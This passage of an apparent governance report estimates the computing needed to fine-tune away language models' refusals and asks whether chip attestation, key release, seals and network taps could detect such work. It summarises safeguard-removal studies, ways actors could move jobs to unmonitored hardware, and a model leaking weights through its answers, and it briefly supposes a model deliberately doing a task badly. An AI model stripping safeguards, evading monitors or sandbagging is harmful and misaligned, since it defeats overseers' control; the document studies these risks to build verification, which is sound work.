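The three jobs pose very different problems for a verifier. The 200 unattested chips in the earlier example provided 144,000 chip-hours in a month. If the chips were A100s, that would be enough to do the smallest job about 25,000 times or the middle one about 250 times, but only a twentieth of the largest.

Spot checks would rarely catch the smallest job. If an auditor checked a tenth of a company's chips each day at random times, the chance of checking any of the job's 32 chips during the 11 minutes it runs would be about 2%. The chance would actually be a little higher, because loading a 2,000 GB model also takes time.

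### Lower efficiency and larger models

Chips often run well below 30% efficiency, particularly on a short job that nobody has bothered to tune. This table shows the effect:

| Efficiency | 10 million tokens, 32 A100s | 1 billion tokens, 32 A100s | 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 minutes | 18 hours | 12 days |
| 10% | 32 minutes | 2.2 days | 37 days |
| 3% | 1.8 hours | 7.4 days | 4 months |

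The middle row may be the most realistic for small jobs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours, using two H200s. By the formula, the chips ran at roughly 10% efficiency if they were training the whole time. Reinforcement learning also tends to be inefficient, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time.

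Larger models raise both requirements. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It needs 3.25 times as many operations per token as the example model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 5,600 GB, so the owner would need at least 70 A100s to hold them. With 80 A100s at 30% efficiency, ten million tokens would take 14 minutes and a billion would take 23 hours. The third job is a fixed number of operations, so it would take the same time for both models on the same number of chips, but the larger model would process fewer tokens.

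Failed attempts also use computing time. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a removal method and kept the best result. Forty tries at the smallest job would take 228 A100-hours, or about seven hours on 32 chips. Forty tries at the billion-token job would take a month. An auditor would be much more likely to notice a month of work, so the number of tries could matter more than the exact size of each one.

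### What the experiments cost

The first studies used models that are now long out of date. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using ten examples and OpenAI's own retraining service. Lermen and colleagues cut the refusal rate of Llama 2-Chat 70B to about 1% for less than $200, including the cost of producing their training material. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the computing needed to remove safeguards fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

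More recent work gives similar figures and shows that adding safeguards takes far more computing than removing them. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), giving a model its safeguards took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and removing them took about three minutes. The experiments used A800s and L40s. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports 232 to 240 GPU-hours on 80 GB A100s to add safeguards to a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning.

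*Token Buncher* (2025) reports that removing a model's safeguards takes 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours. It reports 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours for starting from a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and teaching it to do so without adding safeguards. An outsider who has the finished weights would therefore normally prefer to remove the safeguards.

A developer may not need to remove the safeguards, because it will often have kept versions of its model from before the safety training. Some developers also make versions without refusals for testing. Wallace and colleagues, for example, compared gpt-oss with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's o3. When such a version exists, *V* is zero, and accounting for training hours will not reveal the version.

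None of these experiments used a model with a trillion parameters. The largest open model tested was gpt-oss, with about 120 billion, so the worked examples extrapolate to a model about eight times as large. So far, larger models do not seem to have been harder to strip of their safeguards. Hossain and colleagues scored retrained models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and a 32-billion Qwen model also scored slightly higher than a smaller Qwen model. Both tests were preliminary, but they suggest that the number of tokens needed does not grow much with model size, although each token takes more computing.

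### Whether the model stays capable

Removing a model's safeguards can also ruin the model, which would leave it of little use. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one Qwen model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18% after retraining, when the researchers sought only the most harmful answers and ignored the damage to the model.

They therefore counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its original score. All 21 models they tested, with up to 8 billion parameters, still had at least one such result above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. Lermen and colleagues found no loss on two general tests, and their retrained 70-billion-parameter model did very slightly better than the original.

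OpenAI's experiment is the most relevant to a frontier developer because it used a leading laboratory's methods and staff. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss so that it refused almost no unsafe requests, and its score on a difficult science test fell only slightly.

OpenAI then trained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of "High" capability, its threshold for serious added risk. Retraining mostly gave access to abilities the model already had, which was reassuring for gpt-oss in 2025 but is much less so for a model that is already highly capable when someone removes its safeguards.

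### Whether it will finish a long task

Most of the evidence that safeguards can be removed with little computing concerns single answers. Qi and colleagues trained on single-round conversations and tested with 330 separate instructions. Hossain and colleagues also scored answers one at a time. Help with an illegal seizure of power would probably involve much longer work, such as drafting plans over several weeks or going through officials' messages, and the model would have many chances to refuse.

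Suppose a model refuses at each step with probability *r*. Its chance of completing *k* steps without a refusal is

*Q* = (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each step independently had a 1% chance of refusal, about the rate Lermen and colleagues achieved, a 100-step task would finish without a refusal only 37% of the time. At 0.1%, that would rise to 90%. Real refusals are not independent, and the owner can restart the model whenever it stops. A model that kept working but did the job badly on purpose would be a harder problem for the owner, and a refusal rate does not measure this.

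Wallace and colleagues come closer to testing this. They trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises and tested it in five simulated computer networks, where it had to link many steps together. Overall, their retrained models did worse than o3. But this kind of test measures both skill and willingness, so it is hard to tell whether a model that fails was unwilling or unable to do the task.

Someone who wanted reliable help with long tasks might therefore have to train on long tasks. Records of agents' work can easily run to 100,000 tokens each. At that hypothetical length, ten million tokens would cover only 100 tasks, while a billion would cover 10,000. The 18-hour job therefore deserves to be taken more seriously than the 11-minute one. The ten-year job seems unlikely to be necessary unless the owner wants to teach the model new skills as well as make it comply.

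### Do deeper safeguards raise the bill?

Some safeguards take no computing to remove. Developers often run separate filters that screen requests and answers, and whoever operates the model can switch these off without training it. NIST, the US standards agency, published a test of Kimi K3's hacking skills in which the testers ran American models with such safeguards disabled to measure the models' full abilities.

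Researchers have also tried to make refusals themselves harder to train away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. When other researchers attack the defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. In the run by O'Brien and colleagues, each step covered about 30,000 tokens, so 300 steps of that size would come to about nine million tokens, close to the smallest of the three jobs. This comparison is rough because step sizes vary a lot.

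Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences of this kind, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two badly damaged the Llama models they were meant to protect, cutting scores on the knowledge test from 0.38–0.46 to less than 0.1. A third reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 if the attacker stopped after 64 steps, but an owner with its own chips has no reason to stop there.

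*Deep Ignorance* has the strongest result. O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training text, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this further training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand.

The attempt took two H200s about 17 hours, or 34 GPU-hours, which might cost between $100 and $150 to rent. Training the trillion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take 32 A100s about five and a half hours at 30% efficiency. The attempt failed, so restoring the knowledge would cost more, but nobody knows how much more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this much retraining "is not a very large amount" and that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. Casper and colleagues think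 that even attacks of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That seems too low for this case, given how long the actual run took, but even hundreds of dollars would hardly deter a government.

Finding the right training material could cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it would take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help, which a count of chip-hours would not include.

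The result is of limited help for the safeguards that concern a verifier here. Filtering seems to work on precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does not work on dispositions, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, and other researchers' filtered models have not been consistently harder to retrain to comply with such requests. A model could help someone seize power using ordinary knowledge of history, law and administration, which no developer would want to filter out.

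Filtering has begun to appear in commercial models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit a skill like hacking, which is closely tied to useful ones such as defending computer systems.

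### Why memory limits consumer cards

Gaming cards do not support hardware attestation, and they are fast enough for this work. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 reaches about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly half the speed of an A100. If a single card could hold the trillion-parameter model in memory, at 30% efficiency it would process ten million tokens in 11 hours and a billion in 45 days.

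A card with 24 GB of memory cannot hold weights that take up 2,000 GB. The table shows how many cards or chips it takes just to store the weights of various models. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

| Parameters | Bits for each | Memory | A100s (80 GB) | RTX 4090s (24 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 1 | 2 |
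| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 21 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 84 |
| 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5,600 GB | 70 | 234 |

The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so 63 cards are needed instead of 84. Software can also keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory and feed it to the card in pieces, but the card then spends most of its time waiting for data.

People already use gaming cards for small training jobs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that learn to recognise unsafe requests, used 109 GPU-hours on rented RTX 4090s and cost $88.60, or about 81 cents per GPU-hour. Each training run fitted on one card.

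A job spread over 84 cards runs much less efficiently because the RTX 4090 lacks NVLink. The cards have to exchange data through their host computers and spend much of their time idle. Even at 3% efficiency, 84 of them would finish the ten-million-token job in about an hour and a quarter. Renting all 84 at 81 cents an hour each would cost $68 an hour.

The owner would need about 11 servers with eight cards each, and a network to connect them. That is beyond most people with a gaming PC, but a company or ministry could easily buy the equipment. An organization that already had 32 A100s would have little reason to.

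## How much of that work could move to uncovered hardware?

A company's leadership could move all of this work, and so could a state that has the weights. A few insiders could move the training but would struggle to run the altered model on a large scale. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Developers could encrypt other models' weights so that only attested chips can decrypt them, but a company's leaders could undo this unless outsiders share control of the key.

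The displacement argument is the claim that requiring attestation would push safeguard removal onto uncovered hardware instead of exposing it. It has six premises:

1. The job needs little computing.
2. Uncovered chips are plentiful.
3. The actor can get access to enough of them.
4. The actor can move the model's weights to them.
5. Nobody who would object notices the move.
6. The actor can use the altered model afterwards.

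The argument fails if any one of these is false, so a regulator needs to defeat only one.

### Testing the premises

The middle job in the earlier estimates, training on a billion tokens, takes about 570 A100-hours. If all the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 could work on it together, they would finish in less than a twentieth of a second. The large reinforcement learning run would take them about three minutes. With 1% of their computing power, the first job would take four seconds and the second about five hours.

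The large run would also teach the model new skills, but few people could arrange it without a large organisation behind them.

Chips without H100-style attestation make up at least 39% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales table, or about 7 million H100s' worth. Google's TPUs are the largest share of this, but Google decides who can use them. A100s are easier to get because cloud companies rent them out. At $2 an hour each, 32 of them would cost about $1,500 a day.

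The weights are easy to move once someone can read them. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists Kimi K3's published weights at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a 2-terabyte drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 21 minutes. That size works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter, so 20 A100s could hold the model, compared with 70 at two bytes per parameter.

Scher and Thiergart think strong security could keep a model's weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. They suggest this as a way to monitor how people use the model, but it would also stop work from moving to chips elsewhere. It works less well if the suspect runs the data centre's security.

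Detection depends partly on what verifiers look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones. It treats finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task. Removing safeguards with 32 chips in 18 hours would be too small for either to cover.

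If outsiders checked that covered chips ran only approved weights, the actor would need uncovered chips to run the altered model as well as to train it, and running it would go on for much longer than the training.

### A company's leadership

The people who run an AI company can usually satisfy all six premises. They decide which chips use attestation, who may copy the weights and who sees the records. The company probably already has plenty of uncovered chips, such as TPUs, Trainium chips or H100s with confidential mode off, so the weights might never have to leave the company's data centres.

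If the company already has a version of the model without refusals, the leaders only need uncovered chips to run it on.

Their main risk is that the staff who run the training and give the leaders access to the result could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A job that takes 32 chips less than a day may need very few accomplices.

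### A small group of insiders

Five engineers who wanted to make an altered copy of their employer's model without the leadership's knowledge could probably find the chips to do it. A frontier developer's researchers run many experiments, and one that uses 32 chips for a day would not stand out. If the company watched its own chips too closely, the engineers could rent some.

Getting the weights would be harder. A company worried about theft has good reason to limit who can copy the weights and to log every copy. Unlike their chief executive, the engineers cannot rewrite those rules. Colleagues may also ask what a job is for or find the altered model later.

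The company wants to stop these people as much as any regulator does, so it would have its own reasons to require attestation, check the reports and investigate any that are missing.

### A state with its own fleet

A government with its own data centres controls the chips and decides who may inspect them, but it might lack the model weights. It could order a domestic company to hand them over, persuade the company to cooperate, steal them from abroad or train a model itself. Once it has the weights, it could run the model on undeclared chips, and foreign inspectors who see only the declared ones would not learn about it.

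China's domestic accelerators could handle much of this work. Epoch AI's table includes about 1.25 million Ascend chips sold in 2024 and 2025, and few foreign governments would trust attestation reports from them. Huawei has announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The announcement does not cover retraining the model. The same week, TechNode carried a report that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, which suggests the earlier trouble with training on them may be easing.

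The US government might be able to get model weights without stealing them, because the leading American developers are subject to its courts and agencies. It could then run the weights on its own machines or on a contractor's. A law that made companies attest their chips would not necessarily apply to either.

### Anyone using open weights

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public since November 4, 2026. Someone who downloads them needs only enough chips to use them, and doesn't have to deceive an employer or smuggle anything out. No attestation rule for frontier companies would affect that person.

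The model is strong enough for this to matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Moonshot also had it build a simulation of a walking human over 167 separate assignments, during which it diagnosed its own failures and refined the controller. The simulated person collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it could walk for 11.2 seconds. An altered copy that kept this persistence could carry out long projects as well as answer single questions.

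*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding the first publicly available proprietary model that matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weights model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

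Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task each kind of model can complete and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. By its estimate, the length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. If they are *L* months ahead, the ratio between the two lengths is

*A* = 2<sup>*L*/5.5</sup>

or about 1.74 at the measured lag. An altered closed model could therefore handle tasks about 74% longer than an altered open one. If a company had kept a model private for another three months, the ratio would be about 2.5.

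The lead that closed models have over open ones is a rough measure of what attestation could still protect. Attestation can't restrict abilities that anyone can download, but it might help keep someone from secretly having a better model than everyone else. In a seizure of power, such a lead could matter more than the model's absolute ability, because officials, journalists and rival companies can use open models too. The gap between open and closed models may also be shrinking. Mozilla finds that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models.

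Moonshot's removal of hacking material, which Constantin reported, does not limit the help a downloader could get with planning, persuasion or administration.

### Encrypting the weights

The best reply to the displacement argument is that a developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. Someone could still copy the encrypted file to uncovered chips such as A100s, but those chips could not run the model without the key.

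Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this works. A key-management service holds the key that decrypts the weights. When a server starts its protected environment, the environment creates a temporary public and private key pair and puts the public key in its signed attestation report. The service checks the report against a release policy, which lists the accepted hardware and software. If the report satisfies the policy, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the environment, which alone has the private key needed to decrypt it.

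Companies already sell and use such systems. NVIDIA has published a design for developers who want to run their models on customers' machines without letting them read the weights. Fortanix, a security company that supplies the key-release software, names the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as a user. Microsoft offers key release on its Azure cloud. Cohere, a Canadian developer, runs a service on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode to protect customers' text and its own weights from the cloud operator, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains.

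The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has tested the idea for governance by building a small demonstration with the company Mithril Security. In it, the holder of a powerful model leases it to an untrusted borrower, who runs the model on their own machines but cannot read the weights. The holder receives reliable records of how much computing the borrower uses.

In all these cases, the developer or holder of the model is protecting it from someone else. NVIDIA says the model provider's biggest risk is theft by the owner of the infrastructure. Key release could also stop the five engineers, if they cannot change the policy or find a readable copy of the model. That would be a real gain, because the other premises are probably easiest for insiders to satisfy without anyone at the top agreeing.

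Key release would burden developers that use several kinds of chip. Fortanix lists only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supported accelerators. A policy that required attestation from the accelerator itself would prevent Anthropic's models from running at Amazon's Trainium2 campus in Indiana, and an exception for Trainium would again let work move to uncovered hardware.

The policy also has to specify a program. If it approves a general training program, someone can use attested chips to remove a model's safeguards, and every attestation report will still be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the approved program to use the weights only as needed to run the model, and never to send them out. They suggest letting every party inspect the source code, build the program independently and check that the builds match. This could work for a program that only runs the model. But developers retrain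 their models all the time, so they would need a second approved program for training and a way to check the training data. How to check that data is still an open problem.

### Who can change the release policy?

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The provider's leaders could therefore approve a new program or release the key to an unprotected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who took over a company's cloud administrator account could gain access with "a simple policy edit". The company's leaders could make the same edit without having to steal the account.

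Some services let the owner give up this power. Microsoft's Azure has a setting that permanently prevents anyone from changing a release policy, according to the developer documentation in *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. But an owner who kept a readable copy of the weights could still use that copy. Microsoft would also have to be trustworthy, because its service releases keys based on claims from its own attestation system, as *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* explains.

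Readable copies of the weights normally exist, because developers usually finish training outside a protected environment and encrypt the weights afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two ways to deal with this. The developer can secure the training machines and destroy the readable copy as soon as the weights are encrypted, but an outsider would have to trust the developer's claim that no copy survived. The developer can instead train inside a protected environment, so that even it never has readable weights.

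The second way could defeat the displacement argument even for a company's leadership, but only if it also covered model versions from before the safety training. That would mean keeping much of a frontier training run in confidential mode across thousands of chips, which most existing clusters cannot do.

Even then, somebody has to control the key. A company could split it among *m* holders, so that a machine needs shares from any *k* of them to decrypt the weights. Misusing the key would then take *k* holders, and *m* − *k* + 1 could block its use by withholding their shares. If the threshold is three of five, any three holders could conspire to release the weights or refuse their shares and shut the model down.

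Each holder could run an automatic service that checks every server's attestation report against the agreed policy and releases the holder's share if the report complies. People would need to decide only when someone proposed changing the policy.

The choice of holders matters more than the number. Five directors of the same company add little protection against its leadership. Five American organisations might restrain an American company but would give less protection against the US government, which could put pressure on all of them. To prevent a government from opening the weights under a three-of-five rule, at least three holders must be beyond its reach. Those holders could also shut the model down. Few governments would willingly give foreigners that power over their best model, and a developer might reasonably fear it too.

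Key release does not protect weights that are already public. A later version could be private and encrypted, but people who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro will still have its weights.

### Running the altered model

A few hours of training might be enough to remove a model's safeguards, but someone who wants it to do the work of a large staff must run it for months. Writing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter. The number of chips needed is therefore about

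*n* = 2 × *P* × *c* × *w* / (*s* × *e*)

where *c* is the number of copies at work and *w* is the number of tokens each writes per second. As in the training formulas, *P* is the number of active parameters, *s* a chip's top speed and *e* its efficiency.

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples has 32 billion active parameters. Running 100,000 copies of it, each working on its own task and writing 50 tokens a second, would take about 10,300 A100s at 10% efficiency, or 1% of the A100s and A800s sold since 2022. Each group of 32 A100s would hold one set of weights and run about 312 copies from it.

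Efficiency could well be lower than 10%, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. At 3% efficiency, the same work would need about 34,000 A100s.

The copies also have to read, and an assistant that goes through officials' messages might read ten tokens for every one it writes. Reading is more efficient than writing because the software can process many input tokens at once. If reading reached 30% efficiency, the 100,000 copies would need about 34,000 more A100s for reading alone. Long inputs also take up memory. After storing the weights, each group of 32 chips has 560 GB left, or about 1.8 GB per copy.

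The table uses 10% efficiency for writing. It converts A100s to H100-equivalents to find their share of the computing power sold from 2022 to 2025.

| Work | A100s needed | Share of A100s and A800s sold since 2022 | Share of world computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 copies, writing only | 32 | 0.003% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 100,000 copies, writing only | 10,300 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 copies, each also reading 500 tokens a second | 44,400 | 4.4% | 0.08% |
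| 100,000 copies of a model with 104 billion active parameters, writing only | 33,300 | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| 1 million copies, writing only | 103,000 | 10% | 0.18% |

Even these tiny shares amount to a lot of computing. Running 100,000 copies for a 30-day month takes about 7.4 million A100-hours, roughly 13,000 times as much as the billion-token training job. At $2 an hour, the chips would cost nearly $15 million to rent. At the power rating in Epoch AI's table, they would draw about 4 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Use on this scale would also fall within the range that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers, which is thousands of chips for several months.

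A frontier developer could easily spare the computing power. Epoch AI estimated how much five developers were each using in December 2025, and 10,300 A100s would have been between 0.2% and 0.5% of each developer's total. With the extra reading, the range would be 0.8% to 2.3%. A state with Huawei's Ascend chips could do the basic version with about 4,200 Ascend 910Cs, if they ran as efficiently as the A100s.

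The five engineers could not easily hide a bill of $15 million a month. They might be able to run 300 copies on 32 rented A100s, for about $46,000 a month. That many copies would give a small conspiracy a dangerous amount of help, but far less than a company or a ministry could have.

### What each actor could move

This table assumes that nobody has encrypted the weights.

| Actor | Removing refusals (up to 570 A100-hours) | Adding new skills too (3 million A100-hours) | Running 100,000 copies (10,300 A100s or more) |
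|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| A few insiders | All of it, if they can copy the weights | Very little | Perhaps hundreds of copies |
| A state with its own fleet | All of it, once it has the weights | All of it, with a large enough fleet | All of it, with a large enough fleet |
| Anyone using open weights | All of it | All of it, with about $6 million | All of it, with $15 million or more a month |

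Key release under the company's control could reduce the insiders' row to almost nothing. The leadership's row would fall that far only if outsiders shared the key and no readable copy remained. A state's row would do so only if enough of the keyholders were outside that state's control. The last row would stay the same.

Even very high coverage would leave room for much of this work. If attestation covered 99% of the computing power sold from 2022 to 2025, the remaining 1% would equal about 181,000 H100s. That is enough to run about 5.6 million copies of the trillion-parameter model, counting only the computing power needed to write text. Coverage would have to exceed 99.98% before the uncovered hardware could no longer run 100,000 copies, and the hardware left at that point could still handle the training.

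## Can chips that do not attest be checked in other ways?

Chips that do not attest can be checked in other ways if the owner lets someone attach equipment to them, but most of that equipment is still being designed. Network taps, sealed enclosures and small checking processors could in principle detect 32 accelerators running an undeclared job for a day. The methods that are ready now, such as inspections, power meters and staff interviews, would usually miss such a job. All of the technical methods work only at sites the verifier knows about.

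Thirty-two chips supply 768 chip-hours in a day. If they are A100s, that is enough for the billion-token job in the earlier estimates, with some time left over. At a site with 10,000 chips, those 768 chip-hours are 0.32% of the day's total.

### Why check from outside the chip

A power meter works the same way on an A100, a TPU or a Huawei Ascend, whereas attestation reports from those chips differ or do not exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls methods like power metering "off-chip" and says their main advantage is that they are easy to add to chips already in use.

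The verifier also does not have to trust the chip's maker. The two sides could agree on a simple, open design for the meter or recorder, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. They could hardly do that with a chip as complex and secret as an H100. With such a device, a US verifier could check Huawei's Ascend chips, and a Chinese verifier could check NVIDIA's H100s, without relying on the maker's keys.

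The evidence is less direct, however. A device outside the chip measures its electricity use or the data going in and out, and what the chip is doing has to be inferred from those measurements. Installing the device also requires knowing where the chip is and getting the owner's cooperation.

### Giving existing parts a checking role

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) look for ways to add the extra checking processor mentioned earlier, which they call a "guarantee processor". The fastest is to update the firmware of a processor already in the server.

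Several components in a server might be able to check a chip that does not attest. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which can reach everything in the GPU, including its memory. The network card carries data between servers and can also read GPU memory. The server's management module is easier to replace, but the accelerator's data does not pass through it, so the module's readings would be easier to fake.

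Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, partly because a company other than the accelerator's maker can supply it. Amazon, for example, is putting its own network cards in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. But as of early 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode stopped other companies' devices from reading GPU memory. Unless NVIDIA has since changed this, an owner would have to choose between attesting a chip and letting another company's card inspect it.

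A firmware update usually needs the signature of the company that made the part, so this method restores some of the dependence on manufacturers. The owner may also refuse to install the update. Petrie and Aarne discuss firmware that stops the accelerator unless it receives a new licence every few months, but this restricts a chip only once the chip is running the firmware.

Each guarantee processor would monitor one chip or one server, so the other chips in a group of 10,000 would not hide a job running on 32 of them. The processor would still have to identify what the chips were computing. In the most ambitious version, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations to check the declarations. The log could show that 32 chips had been training a model that the owner had not reported. As with attestation,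 the verifier would also have to examine the training data.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the work involved:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor (reviewing existing parts, then designing a new one) | 12 to 44 |
| A reliable log of each operation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of the log | 14 or more |

That comes to at least 52 person-years, and they put the cost of a major programme at $10 million to $100 million. They think deployment could happen within two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing machines. If makers had to build the parts into new accelerators, those accelerators would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

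Funding started well below this level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists $4.1 million in research grants for such guarantees in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

### Seals and cameras

A guarantee processor is of little use if the owner can secretly disconnect it. Petrie and Aarne therefore want to put the processor and accelerator in an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it. They would borrow methods from nuclear inspectors, who use special seals and round-the-clock cameras. They think a basic version for existing data centres could be ready in one to three years.

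The enclosure needs openings for air or liquid to carry away heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for each NVIDIA B200 chip. It also has to allow for repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day. Not every fault requires opening an enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators so that broken ones can stay in place. An inspector or a camera would have to monitor any repairs that still require opening it.

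Some older seals have reportedly been defeated. Petrie and Aarne reply that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be difficult to hide. That is reassuring if the rule forbids enormous training runs, but less so if 32 chips are enough to break it, because they would fill only four of the 1,250 eight-chip servers at a 10,000-chip site. Inspectors who examined a tenth of the seals would have about a 34% chance of checking at least one of those four servers, so they would probably have to examine every seal.

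Without a guarantee processor or other recorder inside the equipment, seals and cameras show only that it stayed in place. The 32 chips could run the job without anyone touching a seal.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the traffic on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. A device on each cable computes hashes of the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner has to keep the data.

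Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, where computers re-run the work that supposedly produced it. The owner cannot send more innocent-looking data instead, because its hash would not match. The verifier sees the result of the check but not the data.

Much of the design is meant to let rivals use the device without trusting each other's processors. A passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre so that both sides receive the same signal. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed the hashes on the way. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs. The device also rewrites the parts of the traffic's addressing and timing that could carry a hidden message.

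Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. They believe the design could serve clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators but have not yet tested it on real hardware.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one false record is

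*D* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affected 0.1% of records. A short training job might account for a much smaller share of the records, since it exchanges much less data with the outside than a cluster serving millions of customers does.

| Share of records that are false | Chance of finding one in 3,200 checks | Checks needed for a 96% chance |
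|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 320,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.3% | 3.2 million |

The taps also record only what crosses the cluster's boundary. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps do not directly stop a hidden job inside the cluster, but make it harder to get the results out. A model's ordinary answers could still carry hidden information out. The researchers calculate that in the worst case, where the owner controls every answer from 200,000 busy GPUs, a 1-terabyte model could leak out in under three days. They expect more exact re-running to greatly reduce this leakage.

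The taps may be more likely to detect the use of an altered model than its training. Someone using the model from outside the cluster would have to send requests and receive answers, and both would leave hashes for the verifier to sample, perhaps for months.

Taps inside the cluster would show more of the training itself, but they are harder to build, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each second, links between individual chips carry terabytes and links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes, so a single tap could fill a 1-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. The tap would have to record random samples or analyse the data as it passed. Taps between servers are easier to install, but they record less when a job uses fewer servers. If the chips encrypt their traffic, as confidential mode may require, the owner also has to share the keys before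 anyone can read the recordings.

### Re-running the work

Developers normally save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. A verifier could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them with the declared program and data, and check whether the result matches the later copy. Checking random parts of a run this way would test whether the owner had described the run truthfully, using a small fraction of the computation the full run required.

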